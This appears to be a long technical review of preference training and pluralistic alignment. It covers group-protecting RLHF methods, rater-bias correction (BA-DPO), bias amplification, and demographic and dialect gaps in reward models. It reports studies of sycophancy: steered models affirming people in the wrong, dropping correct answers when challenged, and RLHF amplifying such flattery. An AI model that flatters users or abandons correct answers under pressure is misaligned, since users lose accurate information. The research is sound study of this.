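
In the example with three answers, suppose a group's first choice is worth 1 to it, its second 0.5 and its last 0. Always giving A is worth 0 to the smaller group, and always giving B is worth 0.5 to the larger group. Giving A a third of the time and B two thirds of the time is worth 0.67 to both groups, so the method would choose this mixture if nothing kept the new model close to the old one.

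In one experiment, the majority preferred positive text, the minority preferred concise text, and the trained model produced text that was both. However, these preferences were not hard to reconcile, since a concise sentence can easily be positive. *MPO* (2025) adds that training several reward models is expensive and that balancing competing goals makes training unstable.

A system that knows its users' groups can answer each group differently instead of finding one compromise for everybody. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, describe an algorithm that learns different mixtures of answers for different groups, including groups that overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, which they turned into one simulated comparison per person. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group would have valued the best single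 mixture for it 1.28 times as much as what it received. The new algorithm reduced this ratio to 1.08.

### Steering a model towards one group

Developers can also train a model to answer as a chosen group would. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (August 2026), Zhao, Xiao and colleagues tested whether this has side effects, particularly on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Their results cover four small open models and 13 US groups, defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status.

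The training data came from opinion surveys. For each question, the researchers found the group's most common answer and generated chatbot replies that argued for it and others that argued for different answers. They steered the models by naming the group in the prompt, training on the preferred replies alone, or using DPO on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The method thus applies a plurality vote inside each group, so even a large minority has no influence on the preferred reply.

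On new questions, the original models chose the group's most common answer about 40% of the time. Naming the group raised this to 41%, training on preferred replies to 45%, and DPO to 47%. The gain from DPO was 13 percentage points for Democrats but 7 for Republicans, and 9 for women but 3 for men.

To measure flattery, the team used Reddit posts in which people described a conflict and other users had judged the author to be in the wrong. Another language model scored how strongly each reply affirmed the author, from 1 to 5. The researchers also asked factual questions, challenged the answers with "Are you sure?", and counted how often a correct answer became incorrect. Neither test named a group. These are averages over the four models after DPO:

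| Model steered towards | Affirms the author (1–5) | Drops a correct answer when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 2.93 | 10.1% |
| Republicans | 2.66 | 13.1% |

The models steered towards Democrats were more affirming to people in the wrong than those steered towards Republicans, but gave up fewer correct answers. A single sycophancy score would partly hide these differences because they point in opposite directions. The gap in affirmation arose because steering towards Republicans lowered affirmation in all four models and steering towards Democrats raised it in three.

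The higher affirmation score may reflect learned opinions more than flattery. One writer had left work for five hours to visit his grandmother in hospital, and his supervisor later accused him of taking advantage. The most similar training question asked whether people had cut their working hours to balance work and family. The Democratic data favoured "yes" and the Republican data favoured "no". A model that learned the Democratic position may side with the writer because of that position, not to flatter him. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They also trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

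### Small groups, chosen groups and mistaken minorities

Small groups supply little data. Gordon and colleagues' dataset had only 54 conservative Hispanic men, and moderators sometimes asked for more jurors with a particular combination of traits than the dataset contained. In Brodkey and colleagues' method, the guarantee for a group depends on how many of its members supply comparisons. If the raters are a random sample of the population, giving a group that makes up 1% of it the same guarantee as one that makes up 10% takes ten times as many raters.

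Somebody also has to choose the groups. Zhao and colleagues left out people who leaned towards neither party, so no model represented them. Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm protects only groups that the developer names in advance, and it requires data on each user's membership, which may be private. Clustering raters by agreement avoids naming groups, but the developer still decides how much weight each cluster gets. Gordon and colleagues concede that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and they recommend publishing the composition of every jury. Even well-chosen groups do not help against a bias they all share.

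Some minority views are wrong. If three of ten raters believe a false claim about a vaccine, a method that protects minority views will preserve their error. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues therefore treat disagreement as a sign of unreliable data. Their method estimates how reliable each rater is, infers the "true" preference behind the labels, and gives more weight to pairs on which raters agree. They report that it outperforms common RLHF methods on alignment benchmarks.

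This works for the vaccine claim if most raters know the facts. But for the post at the start of this section, it could mark the three dissenters as unreliable because they often disagree with the other seven, even if they understand the post better, like the insider in the slur example.

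## How preference training absorbs and amplifies a shared bias

Methods that protect minorities or model individual raters cannot correct a bias that nearly all raters share, such as a preference for longer answers. Preference training treats that bias as a sign of quality and can make the model almost always produce what raters only slightly favoured.

### A bias term for each rater

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that a rater's choice depends only on how good the two answers are. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, add a term for the rater's leaning. Let δ(y) be 1 if answer y has some feature, such as a list, and 0 if it doesn't. Rater k then prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

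$$P_k(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) + \theta_k\,\delta(y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \theta_k\,\delta(y_2)\big)$$

The bias θ_k is the extra reward that rater k gives to any answer with the feature. If θ_k is 1 and two answers are equally good, the rater picks the one with the feature 73% of the time. An answer with the feature that is one point worse still wins half the time against one without it. When both answers have the feature, or neither does, the bias has no effect.

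Each rater's bias consists of the average bias of all raters and a personal deviation from it:

$$\theta_k = \bar\theta + \varepsilon_k$$

The language model is given the prompt and the answer but not the rater's identity. It can therefore learn a rule such as "add 1 to every answer that has a list", which depends only on the answer, but it cannot follow "add 2 when Anna is judging and subtract 2 when Ben is", which depends on the rater. As a result, the trained model can absorb the raters' average bias but not each rater's deviation from it.

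The deviations affect how much of the shared bias the model learns. Suppose half of the raters have a bias of 3 and the other half a bias of −1, for an average of 1. Given two equally good answers, the two halves choose the one with the feature 95% and 27% of the time, or 61% overall. A model fitted to the pooled votes gives the feature a bonus of only 0.45. Disagreement among raters dilutes a shared bias, but averaging does not remove it, even when every rater works alone. The same is true of the effect of strain that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe.

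### How a mild leaning becomes a near-certainty

Say training has given a feature a bonus of c in the reward. The exact solution of preference training multiplies the old probability of each answer by e^(r/β), so the odds of an answer with the feature, against the same answer without it, change as follows:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times e^{c/\beta}$$

A bonus of 0.2 is small. It corresponds to raters who choose the answer with the feature 55% of the time. But with β at 0.1, the odds rise 7.4-fold, and a feature that used to appear in half of the answers now appears in 88% of them. The table shows the result for other values, always starting from 50%:

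| Bonus c | Raters' votes for the feature | Output, β = 1 | Output, β = 0.5 | Output, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 62% | 73% | 99.3% |

The output matches the votes only in the β = 1 column, and only because the old model used the feature half of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that both conditions are necessary in general. Without any penalty for moving away from the old model, a 51% to 49% preference is enough to make the new model always give the majority's answer.

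The increase also depends on how often the old model used the feature. With c at 0.2 and β at 0.1, a feature that appeared in 5% of answers rises to 28%, and one that appeared in 95% rises to 99.3%. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derive a more general form of the same mechanism in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). In their formula, the change in a feature's rate is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the old rate, so training changes little if the old model almost always or almost never used the feature.

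They also show that the average bonus can mislead when training pushes hard. Suppose that all answers without a feature have a reward of 0. Among answers with the feature, 95% have a reward of −0.2 and 5% have a reward of 1, so the average is −0.14, which suggests that training will make the feature less common. With β at 1, the feature's rate falls from 50% to 48%. With β at 0.1, it rises to 99.9%, because the new model mostly gives the few answers with a reward of 1. In practice, the average seems a useful guide. When Shapira and colleagues tested answers that agreed with a user's mistake, the gap in average reward correctly predicted whether stronger selection would make such answers more or less common.

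Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with one that rewards varied output, so that the model gives answers in the proportions that the reward model implies. In tests on two language models, this reduced their measure of the mismatch by 29% and 41%. The method can stop training from amplifying the raters' bias, but it does not remove that bias. If raters favoured an irrelevant feature 55% of the time, a model that matched their votes perfectly would do the same.

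### Planted biases about names

Ferrara and colleagues try to remove the raters' shared bias during training. Their method, bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), adds bias terms to the ordinary DPO formula and estimates them together with the language model. A developer has to specify in advance which feature of an answer the bias concerns, and a program has to be able to detect that feature in each answer. The finished language model does not contain the bias terms.

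The correction changes how much comparisons affect training. At the start of DPO, when the model has no preference yet, every comparison normally has a weight of 0.5. If the estimated bias towards a feature is 0.7, a win for the answer with the feature has a weight of 0.33, because bias already explains part of the win. A win for the answer without the feature has a weight of 0.67. Comparisons in which the answers do not differ on the feature keep their normal weight.

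The researchers knew of no public preference dataset that identified its raters and contained markers of gender or race, so they made one. They took 7,177 pairs of chatbot answers from an existing dataset and added signatures to most of them. The first names in the signatures came from lists used in discrimination research, and each was coded as female or male and as Black or white. In a fifth of the pairs, the two answers were identical except for the name.

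Sixty simulated raters then voted, four on each pair. Their choices followed the formula with the bias term, and on average they favoured woman-coded names and Black-coded names, each by about 1 point. All three groups of 20 raters favoured woman-coded names, but one leaned towards white-coded names. Before preference training, the language models used both kinds of name about equally often, so any large shift had to come from the votes.

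The table shows how much probability each model gave to the favoured names when prompted to sign its answer. "Group balancing" gives more weight to whichever group's votes the model currently fits worst.

| Model | Training | Woman-coded names | Black-coded names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) | Before preference training | 49.8% | 51.7% |
| | DPO | 96.4% | 99.1% |
| | BA-DPO, one shared bias | 54.9% | 60.8% |
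| | Group balancing | 92.7% | 94.1% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | Before preference training | 46.5% | 52.1% |
| | DPO | 96.7% | 98.6% |
| | BA-DPO, one shared bias | 49.2% | 55.5% |
| | Group balancing | 94.5% | 90.4% |

BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift that DPO caused, and group balancing removed 4% to 18%. The results for DPO and BA-DPO on a third model, Mistral 7B, were nearly the same as on Llama.

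The raters' votes were much less extreme than the models trained on them. In pairs that differed only in the name, the woman-coded name won 72% of the votes and the Black-coded name 67%. The figure for Black-coded names is lower because the dissenting group's votes partly cancelled the others. With β at 0.1, the amplification formula gives over 99.8% for both kinds of name, so training had not yet reached the exact solution after 1,000 steps. The shift was larger for Black-coded names even though the vote was closer, which suggests that how far a model moves in a limited time depends on more than the vote margin.

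The experiment supports the claim that individual raters' deviations stay out of the model. A version of BA-DPO that estimated every rater's deviation produced almost the same language model as the version with one shared bias. A developer can therefore make the correction without knowing which rater cast which vote. A developer who does know could use the estimated biases, which correlated at 0.95 and 0.98 with the planted ones, to find strongly biased raters, although the researchers recommend treating such estimates as personal data.

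The test favoured the method because the simulated votes came from the formula that the method assumes. Real prejudice may depend on the topic, or appear only when a certain name and writing style occur together, and a single number per rater would not capture that.

The success rate also depends on what is measured. The percentages in the table are probabilities over a list of 89 names. When the small model wrote signatures, it used a common setting that drops improbable words. Many Black-coded names in the list begin with the same few letters, which makes those beginnings relatively probable, so 79% of the signatures had a Black-coded name even before preference training. The share was 100% after DPO and 91% after BA-DPO, so the correction undid less than half of the shift in the text that users would see. Ferrara and colleagues prefer the probabilities because three names made up 87% of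 the signatures after DPO, and such a sample is weak evidence about Black-coded names in general. That is a good reason for a study of training, but someone who audits a product should also count the signatures.

### Length and formatting with real raters

For real votes the researchers used MultiPref. After removing ties, they had about 30,800 votes from 227 raters. They counted an answer as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. Longer answers won 73% of such comparisons. The table gives the average length of the models' answers to new prompts, in tokens (words or pieces of words):

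| Training | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 289 | 310 |
| DPO | 385 | 378 |
| BA-DPO, one shared bias | 341 | 344 |

DPO lengthened answers by 96 tokens in the small model and 68 in the large one, and BA-DPO removed about half of the increase. It is hard to say whether half is too little, since longer answers are sometimes better.

The researchers also checked how well each model's implicit reward predicted votes it had not seen. After DPO, the small model was 12.6 percentage points more accurate on pairs that differed clearly in length than on other pairs, which suggests that it had learned to treat length as a reason to prefer an answer. BA-DPO reduced this gap to 1.9 points. R-DPO, a method designed to correct length bias, removed 77% of the added tokens, but its gap was −4 points because the model had begun to favour the shorter answer.

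It is unclear whether shortening the answers made them worse. Another reward model judged the results, and for the large model, the scores rose with answer length. A judge that favours long answers, as the raters did, cannot show whether removing that bias did any harm.

Raters preferred answers with Markdown (the simple code that produces headings, lists and bold text) in 73% of comparisons against answers without it, the same rate as for longer answers. Yet DPO hardly changed how often the models used formatting. The share of formatted answers rose from 58% to 62% in the small model, which is within the variation between training runs, and from 56.0% to 56.7% in the large one. The bias had still entered the implicit reward, since both models predicted votes 7 points better when the two answers differed in formatting.

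Ferrara and colleagues do not explain the difference, but two causes seem plausible. Only 26% of the votes concerned pairs that differed in formatting, while 59% concerned pairs that differed in length, so training had fewer examples of the formatting preference to learn from. The formatting rate was also adjusted for length, so any extra formatting that came with longer answers did not count.

Preference training can amplify a bias toward formatting even when few examples show it. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed all answers with bold text or lists from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. When two answers differed only in that one had a list, the model chose the list 51% of the time. This rose to 77.5% when the team added pairs in which the answer with a list always won, making up 0.7% of the data. The same share of pairs favouring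 bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. Such a small share may have been enough because the rest of the data contained no formatted answers that lost.

Zhang and colleagues next had such reward models rank five answers to each prompt, all written by Llama 3 8B, and used the best and worst for DPO. Every resulting model used more bold text and more lists than the original model, including the one whose reward model was trained without planted pairs. The labels all came from a reward model, whose preferences were probably more consistent than those of 227 people. The team also counted formatted answers without adjusting for length.

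### What votes cannot settle

Suppose all raters prefer answers with lists, so that a list wins 73% of comparisons between otherwise equal answers. The raters may be unbiased, with lists deserving a reward of 1 because they are easier to read. Or lists may deserve no extra reward, and every rater has a bias of 1 toward them. A reward of 0.4 combined with a bias of 0.6 also fits. All three explanations predict the same votes, so collecting more votes cannot show which is true.

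Ferrara and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If one adds any amount to the reward of every answer with the feature and subtracts the same amount from every rater's bias, the probability of every vote stays the same. The votes do determine how much raters' biases differ, provided that shared comparisons link the raters, directly or through others. If Anna favours lists by 1 point more than Ben does, the votes can show that difference, but not whether Anna is biased towards lists, Ben is biased against them, or both.

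Someone therefore has to choose a baseline. The default in BA-DPO is the old model, so that training leaves the feature about as common as it was. Any bias the old model had then remains. The alternative is a target, such as using woman-coded names half of the time. To move a model from its current rate p to a target t, the reward for the feature has to change by

$$c = \beta\left[\log\frac{t}{1-t} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right]$$

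After DPO, the large model gave woman-coded names 96.7% of the probability, so reaching 50% with β at 0.1 takes a change of −0.34.

The researchers tried this on the small model after DPO, without using any new votes. They took the model's own answers, swapped the names in the signatures and continued training with a fixed offset. The calculated offset was not quite enough and left both rates at about 75%. After they adjusted for the shortfall, the rates were 50% for woman-coded names and 47% for Black-coded names, averaged over three runs.

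A target of one half is easy to defend for names, but nobody has a comparable figure for the right length of an answer. The researchers suggest that judgements from a few raters known to be unbiased could set the baseline. For length, however, one would first have to decide how much an unbiased rater should like long answers.

The votes don't determine the baseline, so BA-DPO's results depend on its training settings as well as its formula. BA-DPO settled on the old model in every experiment because the language model starts out identical to the old model, and the bias term, which has a much faster learning rate, absorbs most of the shared preference before the language model can. When the researchers quadrupled the language model's learning rate in one test, BA-DPO removed 72% and 55% of the two name biases, down from 93% and 84%, although its estimate of the bias barely changed. The researchers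 also tried giving each of the 227 MultiPref raters a separate bias term, with no shared term. Each term then changed only when that rater's votes came up, and the method removed just 17% of the added length.

### Reward models and human majorities

Another possible baseline is what people choose when two answers differ mainly in one feature. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this for five features, including length, list structure, jargon and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add a feature, for example by padding it, and then rewrite that version to remove the feature. Comparing two rewritten versions reduces the risk that other effects of rewriting decide the choice. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the team compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models.

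On average across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. They disagreed least on structure, at about 15%. The reward models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people preferred it about as often. The reward models chose the padded version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%. For both jargon and vagueness, reward models and people disagreed on more than half of the pairs. If the two sets of choices about jargon were unrelated, they would disagree about 49% of the time, so the reward models' choices on this feature were no help in predicting the human majority's.

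The researchers suspect that reward models exaggerate slight leanings in their training data. They examined 2,500 of the comparisons used to train the four models. When only one of the two answers was structured, it had won 65.5% of the time. The reward models favored the structured answer 89.5% of the time, which does look like amplification. However, this happened to bring them in line with the people in the test.

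With jargon, the reward models did not amplify the preference in their training data. Answers with jargon had won 54.4% of such comparisons in that data, and the models chose jargon slightly less often. They conflicted with the human majority because the people in the test disliked jargon much more than the training votes would suggest. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest this is because a feature stands out more when it is the only difference between two answers. In ordinary data, technical terms may also appear in more expert answers. A reward model can therefore disagree with a human majority without having amplified its raters' bias.

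Raters in the MultiPref experiment chose the longer answer 73% of the time, but people who saw the same content with and without padding usually chose the shorter version. The comparison is loose because the raters and prompts were different, but it suggests that much of the apparent preference for length is a preference for the additional content that longer answers usually have. Some of the length bias of about 0.8 that BA-DPO estimated on the small model may therefore be a reward for content.

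The human baseline is rough. Going by the agreement figures, the three judges were unanimous on only about one in six length pairs, so the "majority" was usually two of the three. They were unanimous on over half of the vagueness pairs, but there the judges were the researchers themselves, because the questions required specialist knowledge.

Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on new comparisons to bring their preferences closer to people's. They took pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, added it to the losing answer and kept the original preference label. Average disagreement between the models and people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 23 percentage points for vagueness, 17 for jargon and 3 for length, though the change for length could easily be chance. For structure, it rose by about 5 points. This method trains a reward model to penalise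 the feature, which helps when people dislike it but overcorrects when the model already agreed with them, as it did about structure.

### Correcting one feature can disturb another

BA-DPO corrects only the features that a developer declares. In the experiment with names, Ferrara and colleagues also tested declaring only gender. The small model's rate for Black-coded names stayed at 98.6%, and the method removed only 28% of the gender bias. The model had learned to favour the names of Black women, so its uncorrected racial bias reintroduced much of the gender bias.

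R-DPO, a more drastic example, cut the small model's answers to 138 tokens at its published strength, less than half their length before preference training. Meanwhile, the share of formatted answers rose to 70%, from 62% under DPO. Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model that other researchers had retrained to reduce several known biases. It chose bold text less often than its predecessor (77.5% of the time, down from 95.5%) but lists more often (84%, up from 68.5%).

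In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) offer a general explanation for such cases. Features that raters like tend to occur together, and each is partly a sign of quality. If a developer penalizes one, training can still raise the reward through the others. They trained a small Llama model with a reward model and subtracted points for every token. Answers became shorter, as intended, but also expressed more confidence. The model got fewer open factual questions right, although its score on a multiple-choice test did not change. Without the length penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, so the penalty must have caused the shift.

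Ordinary tests can fail to show whether a correction for bias worked. A developer typically measures how strongly the reward depends on length in a fixed set of answers and then subtracts that dependence. The correction looks perfect when checked on the same set, because the calculation guarantees it. But the newly trained model writes different answers, and length, confidence and formatting may be related differently in them. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score based only on the fixed set can tell whether a correction removed a bias, moved it to another feature or went too far, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer. They recommend training or selecting with the corrected reward and then measuring several features of the new output, along with its correctness.

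None of the 30 published corrections surveyed came with enough evidence of this kind. Ferrara and colleagues provide some of it by measuring what their trained models write, but they do not report whether the model that BA-DPO corrected for length used more formatting or sounded more certain than before.

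## Whose preferences reward models and chatbots carry

Corrections such as BA-DPO address biases that most raters share. If groups of raters have different biases, a model trained mainly on one group's choices may move towards that group's views.

The best-known evidence that training on human feedback shifts the opinions in language models' answers dates from 2023. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. Models that had not been trained on human feedback came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics. Models that had been came closer to liberal, well-educated and higher-earning people.

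The comparison could not show that raters caused the shift, because a company that trains a model on feedback also writes the guidelines, chooses the prompts and usually adds example answers. To isolate the raters' effect, researchers have to train otherwise identical models on different groups' ratings.

### Models trained on one group's ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct experiment of this kind in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five chatbot answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, giving 27,375 ratings. Some answers were highly offensive because the model had no safety filtering and the team sometimes told it to reply as a believer in patriarchy. Raters of the same answer gave it different scores in 85% of cases.

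According to the paper, men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black raters found them 44% more emotionally aware than white raters did. These percentages are changes in odds, and the changes in the ratings themselves are smaller. The last column below shows what each one means if 40% of the comparison group agrees that an answer has the quality:

| Raters compared | Quality | Change in odds of a higher rating | Share agreeing, instead of 40% |
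|---|---|---|---|
| Men against women | Toxicity | −18% | 35% |
| Men against women | Stereotypical bias | −21% | 35% |
| Conservatives against liberals | Emotional awareness | +27% | 46% |
| Conservatives against liberals | Sensitivity | +28% | 46% |
| Black against white raters | Emotional awareness | +44% | 49% |
| Black against white raters | Sensitivity | +58% | 51% |
| Ages 51–60 against 18–30 | Helpfulness | −41% | 28% |

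The regression included a term for each rater and estimated 70 effects. These seven were significant, while chance alone would produce three or four, so most of the seven are probably real. American and German raters did not differ significantly on any quality, and Black and white raters gave almost the same toxicity ratings.

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven open models, of 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings gave emotionally aware answers 4.9 percentage points more often than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and the gap between models trained on white and Black raters' ratings was 4.6 points.

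Black and conservative raters gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, but the models trained on those ratings scored lower on it. Leniency is a likely reason. If a group gives high marks to mediocre answers, more of those answers are marked as preferred in the training pairs. By the same logic, women's stricter toxicity ratings would produce a less toxic model.

The scores also depend on what GPT-4o-mini counts as emotional awareness. Two experts checked 50 answers and agreed with its scores 85% of the time, but nobody asked Black or conservative raters which model they found more emotionally aware. Models trained on these groups' ratings may suit them better than the scores suggest.

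Testing seven models shows that the gaps do not depend on one architecture, but all seven learned from the same sets of ratings. Each model therefore repeats any chance peculiarities of those raters and the answers they saw. Only 138 of the raters were Black. Randomly assigned groups, like those in Orlikowski and colleagues' toxicity test, would show how large a gap chance alone produces.

### Rating scales and majority votes

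Ali and colleagues conclude that technical choices affected the models even more than the choice of raters. They report that a five-point scale reduced toxicity 22% more than a yes-or-no scale, and that keeping every rating reduced it 53% more than a majority vote. Those percentages are relative to the total reduction from training, while the group effects are differences in score. In the same units, they look like this:

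| What differed in training | Outcome | Gap in score |
|---|---|---|
| Women's or men's ratings | Toxicity | 0.035 |
| White or Black raters' ratings | Emotional awareness | 0.046 |
| Liberals' or conservatives' ratings | Emotional awareness | 0.049 |
| Five-point or yes-or-no scale | Toxicity | 0.044 |
| All ratings or majority vote | Toxicity | 0.084 |
| DPO or GRPO, another training algorithm | Toxicity | 0.139 |

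The effect of the rating scale is about as large as the effects of the raters' groups, though the comparison is rough because the two outcomes have different scales. The models trained on the yes-or-no version also had less data to learn from, because that version left out all neutral ratings.

The comparison between all ratings and a majority vote did not hold the amount of data constant either. Keeping every rating gave 5,475 toxicity ratings, while a majority vote left one label for each of the 1,761 answers. Keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed left about 260. These are the reductions in toxicity from each method:

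| Method | Labels per answer | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | About three | 0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the scale | One | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | One | 0.158 |
| One rater's score | One | 0.146 |
| Full agreement only | One, for about 15% of answers | 0.039 |

The experiment is good evidence for using all the scores that a developer has paid for, but weak evidence that minority views made the models safer. The researchers infer that disagreement carries useful information and that majority votes suppress minority views. But averaging did almost as well as keeping every score, even though it erases disagreement (scores of 1 and 5 average the same as two scores of 3). This suggests a simpler explanation. Three people using a five-point scale often give three different scores, and majority voting then picks one at random, which would explain why it barely beat using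 one rater.

### Whether a rater's country leaks through

Raters could also pass on opinions through conversations that have nothing to do with those opinions. A small experiment at Stanford tested this with chatbot ratings from PRISM. The researchers used DPO to train four copies of a model with half a billion parameters, each on neutral conversations from raters in a different country (the United States, Britain, Chile or Mexico). They then asked the models questions from international opinion surveys.

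No model reliably matched its own raters' country better than the other countries. The estimated advantage ranged from −0.033 to 0.022 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, and every margin of error included zero. All four models resembled American and British opinion most, including the two trained on Chilean and Mexican ratings. Attempts to tell the American and British models apart by their writing style succeeded 52.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for always guessing the more common of the two.

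This test could have missed a larger effect. Each model learned from only about 600 pairs of answers, and an answer needed a lead of only two points on a 100-point scale to win its pair. Ghafouri and colleagues found PRISM raters whose scores for an identical answer differed by 15 points or more, so the preferences in many of these pairs were probably little more than noise.

### Opinions and stereotypes in finished reward models

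Most audits start from reward models that somebody else has trained. The Oxford researcher Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, extended Santurkar and colleagues' method to seven published reward models. A reward model does not answer questions, so Elle had each one score every answer option and turned the scores into percentages. Alignment with a group is then

$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

averaged over the questions. N is the number of options, and W is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one set of answers into the other, multiplied by how many steps along the scale it has to move.

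Alignment depended more on the reward model than on the demographic group, but the order of the groups by alignment was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models aligned most with people from the American South with less formal education, and less with some religious groups and people with more extreme politics. Santurkar and colleagues, by contrast, found that chatbots shifted towards educated liberals.

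The method may produce part of this ranking. Suppose a reward model gives four options nearly equal scores, or about 25% each. Its alignment is 0.90 with a group that splits 40, 20, 20 and 20%, but only 0.70 with a group that splits 70, 10, 10 and 10%. A model that favours no option therefore appears to represent the most divided group best. People with extreme politics probably agree with one another more than members of most groups do, which would lower their alignment with any such model. Comparing each group with a flat distribution would show how much of the ranking this effect explains.

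Elle also tested for stereotypes. In one item, a Christian and a Muslim flee the scene of a bombing, and the question is who planted the bomb. Some versions add that the Christian confessed. In the others, the right answer is that nobody can tell. The reward models showed stereotypes on such items, but the stereotypes differed between models. Naming a target group in the prompt did not steer the models away from their biases.

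### Agreement with different groups of users

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, measured how often nine reward models ranked pairs of answers in the same order as PRISM participants did. For each characteristic, the team subtracted the agreement rate of the worst-served group from that of the best-served one:

| Characteristic | Smallest gap among the nine models | Largest gap |
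|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.8 points | 5.6 points |
| Education | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| Command of English | 4.2 | 11.1 |
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 |

The researchers name location, ethnicity and religion as the most critical characteristics. But the gap between the best and worst groups tends to grow with the number of groups, and the averages of small groups vary the most by chance. The study had ten religious groups and three genders, so chance alone would make the gap larger for religion than for gender. PRISM participants also wrote their own prompts, so a group that often asks about disputed topics, or receives answers that are close to each other in quality, will agree less with any reward model.

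The team also had reward models score answers that gave different groups' viewpoints on controversial questions. Non-religious viewpoints scored higher than those of any religion. However, language models wrote all the answers, so low scores for a Muslim or Buddhist viewpoint may reflect how GPT-4o imitates a Muslim or a Buddhist.

To reduce the gaps, the researchers trained two reward models to give such paired viewpoints equal scores. In the larger model, the average gap in agreement fell from 5.5 to 3.1 points, but the score on difficult chat comparisons also fell, from 84.9 to 73.9. A reward model that gave everything the same score would have no gap between viewpoints but could not tell better responses from worse ones, so the method itself causes some of this loss.

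### Reward models and African American English

Toxicity classifiers often treat dialect as a sign of abuse. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar bias in 17 reward models. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and used grammar and spelling rules to translate the prompts and answers into African American English (AAE). All 17 models picked the better answer less often after translation. The drop averaged four percentage points across the models and was significant for 12 of them.

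One prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. With the original wording, a reward model scored a refusal above an answer that gave "1234". When researchers dropped the verb and the possessive ending, as the grammar of African American English (AAE) allows, the same model scored "1234" above the refusal.

In a second test, the researchers compared the scores of each answer in its two versions. All 17 models scored the mainstream English version higher, by between 0.44 and 1.03 standard deviations. But on texts written and translated by people, only six models gave significantly higher scores to mainstream English, and nine to AAE. Most of these texts were AAE tweets that people had translated into mainstream English. With both sets of texts, the original tended to score higher than the translation. Some of the apparent dialect bias may therefore be a bias against awkward wording, especially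 since AAE speakers had rated the naturalness of texts produced by the spelling rules at only 3 out of 5. The human texts had no prompts, though, and it is unclear how that affects reward models' scores.

The base model may process AAE less accurately because it was trained on less of it, so the drop in accuracy does not show that raters disliked AAE.

### What comes from the base model

Developers build a reward model from an existing language model, called the base model, which already has leanings before it is trained on any preference comparisons. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that part of what looks like human preference in a reward model comes from the base model. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers had reward models score one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. A model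 based on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, and one based on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

To test this more widely, the team used 54 such prompts and a word list from psychology that sorts words into agency, such as "success" and "skills", and communion, such as "friends" and "relationships". Across ten published reward models, those built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those built on Gemma did. The difference was moderate, about 0.4 standard deviations. The probabilities that Llama and Gemma gave to these words showed the same split before any preference training.

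The researchers then trained their own reward models with identical settings and data. On 77,000 comparisons, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed during the first third of training but then persisted. On another dataset, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the gap, and both models still differed from a third, Alibaba's Qwen.

A base model's leanings can reach a chatbot in two ways. They affect the reward model's scores, and the usual penalty in preference training keeps the chatbot close to its own base model. Changing the raters would not remove either influence.

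This is strong evidence that raters do not determine everything in a reward model, but its scope is narrow. The tests used one-word answers, and a preference for "Freedom" over "Love" is not a bias against any group. The study does not show how much of the agreement gap between religions, for example, comes from pretraining.

### Separating the two explanations

An audit can separate the two explanations only by holding one fixed. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained seven base models on the same preference data. They then gave each reward model two copies of the same answer, one beginning with "I am a woman." and the other with "I am a man." or with nothing added.

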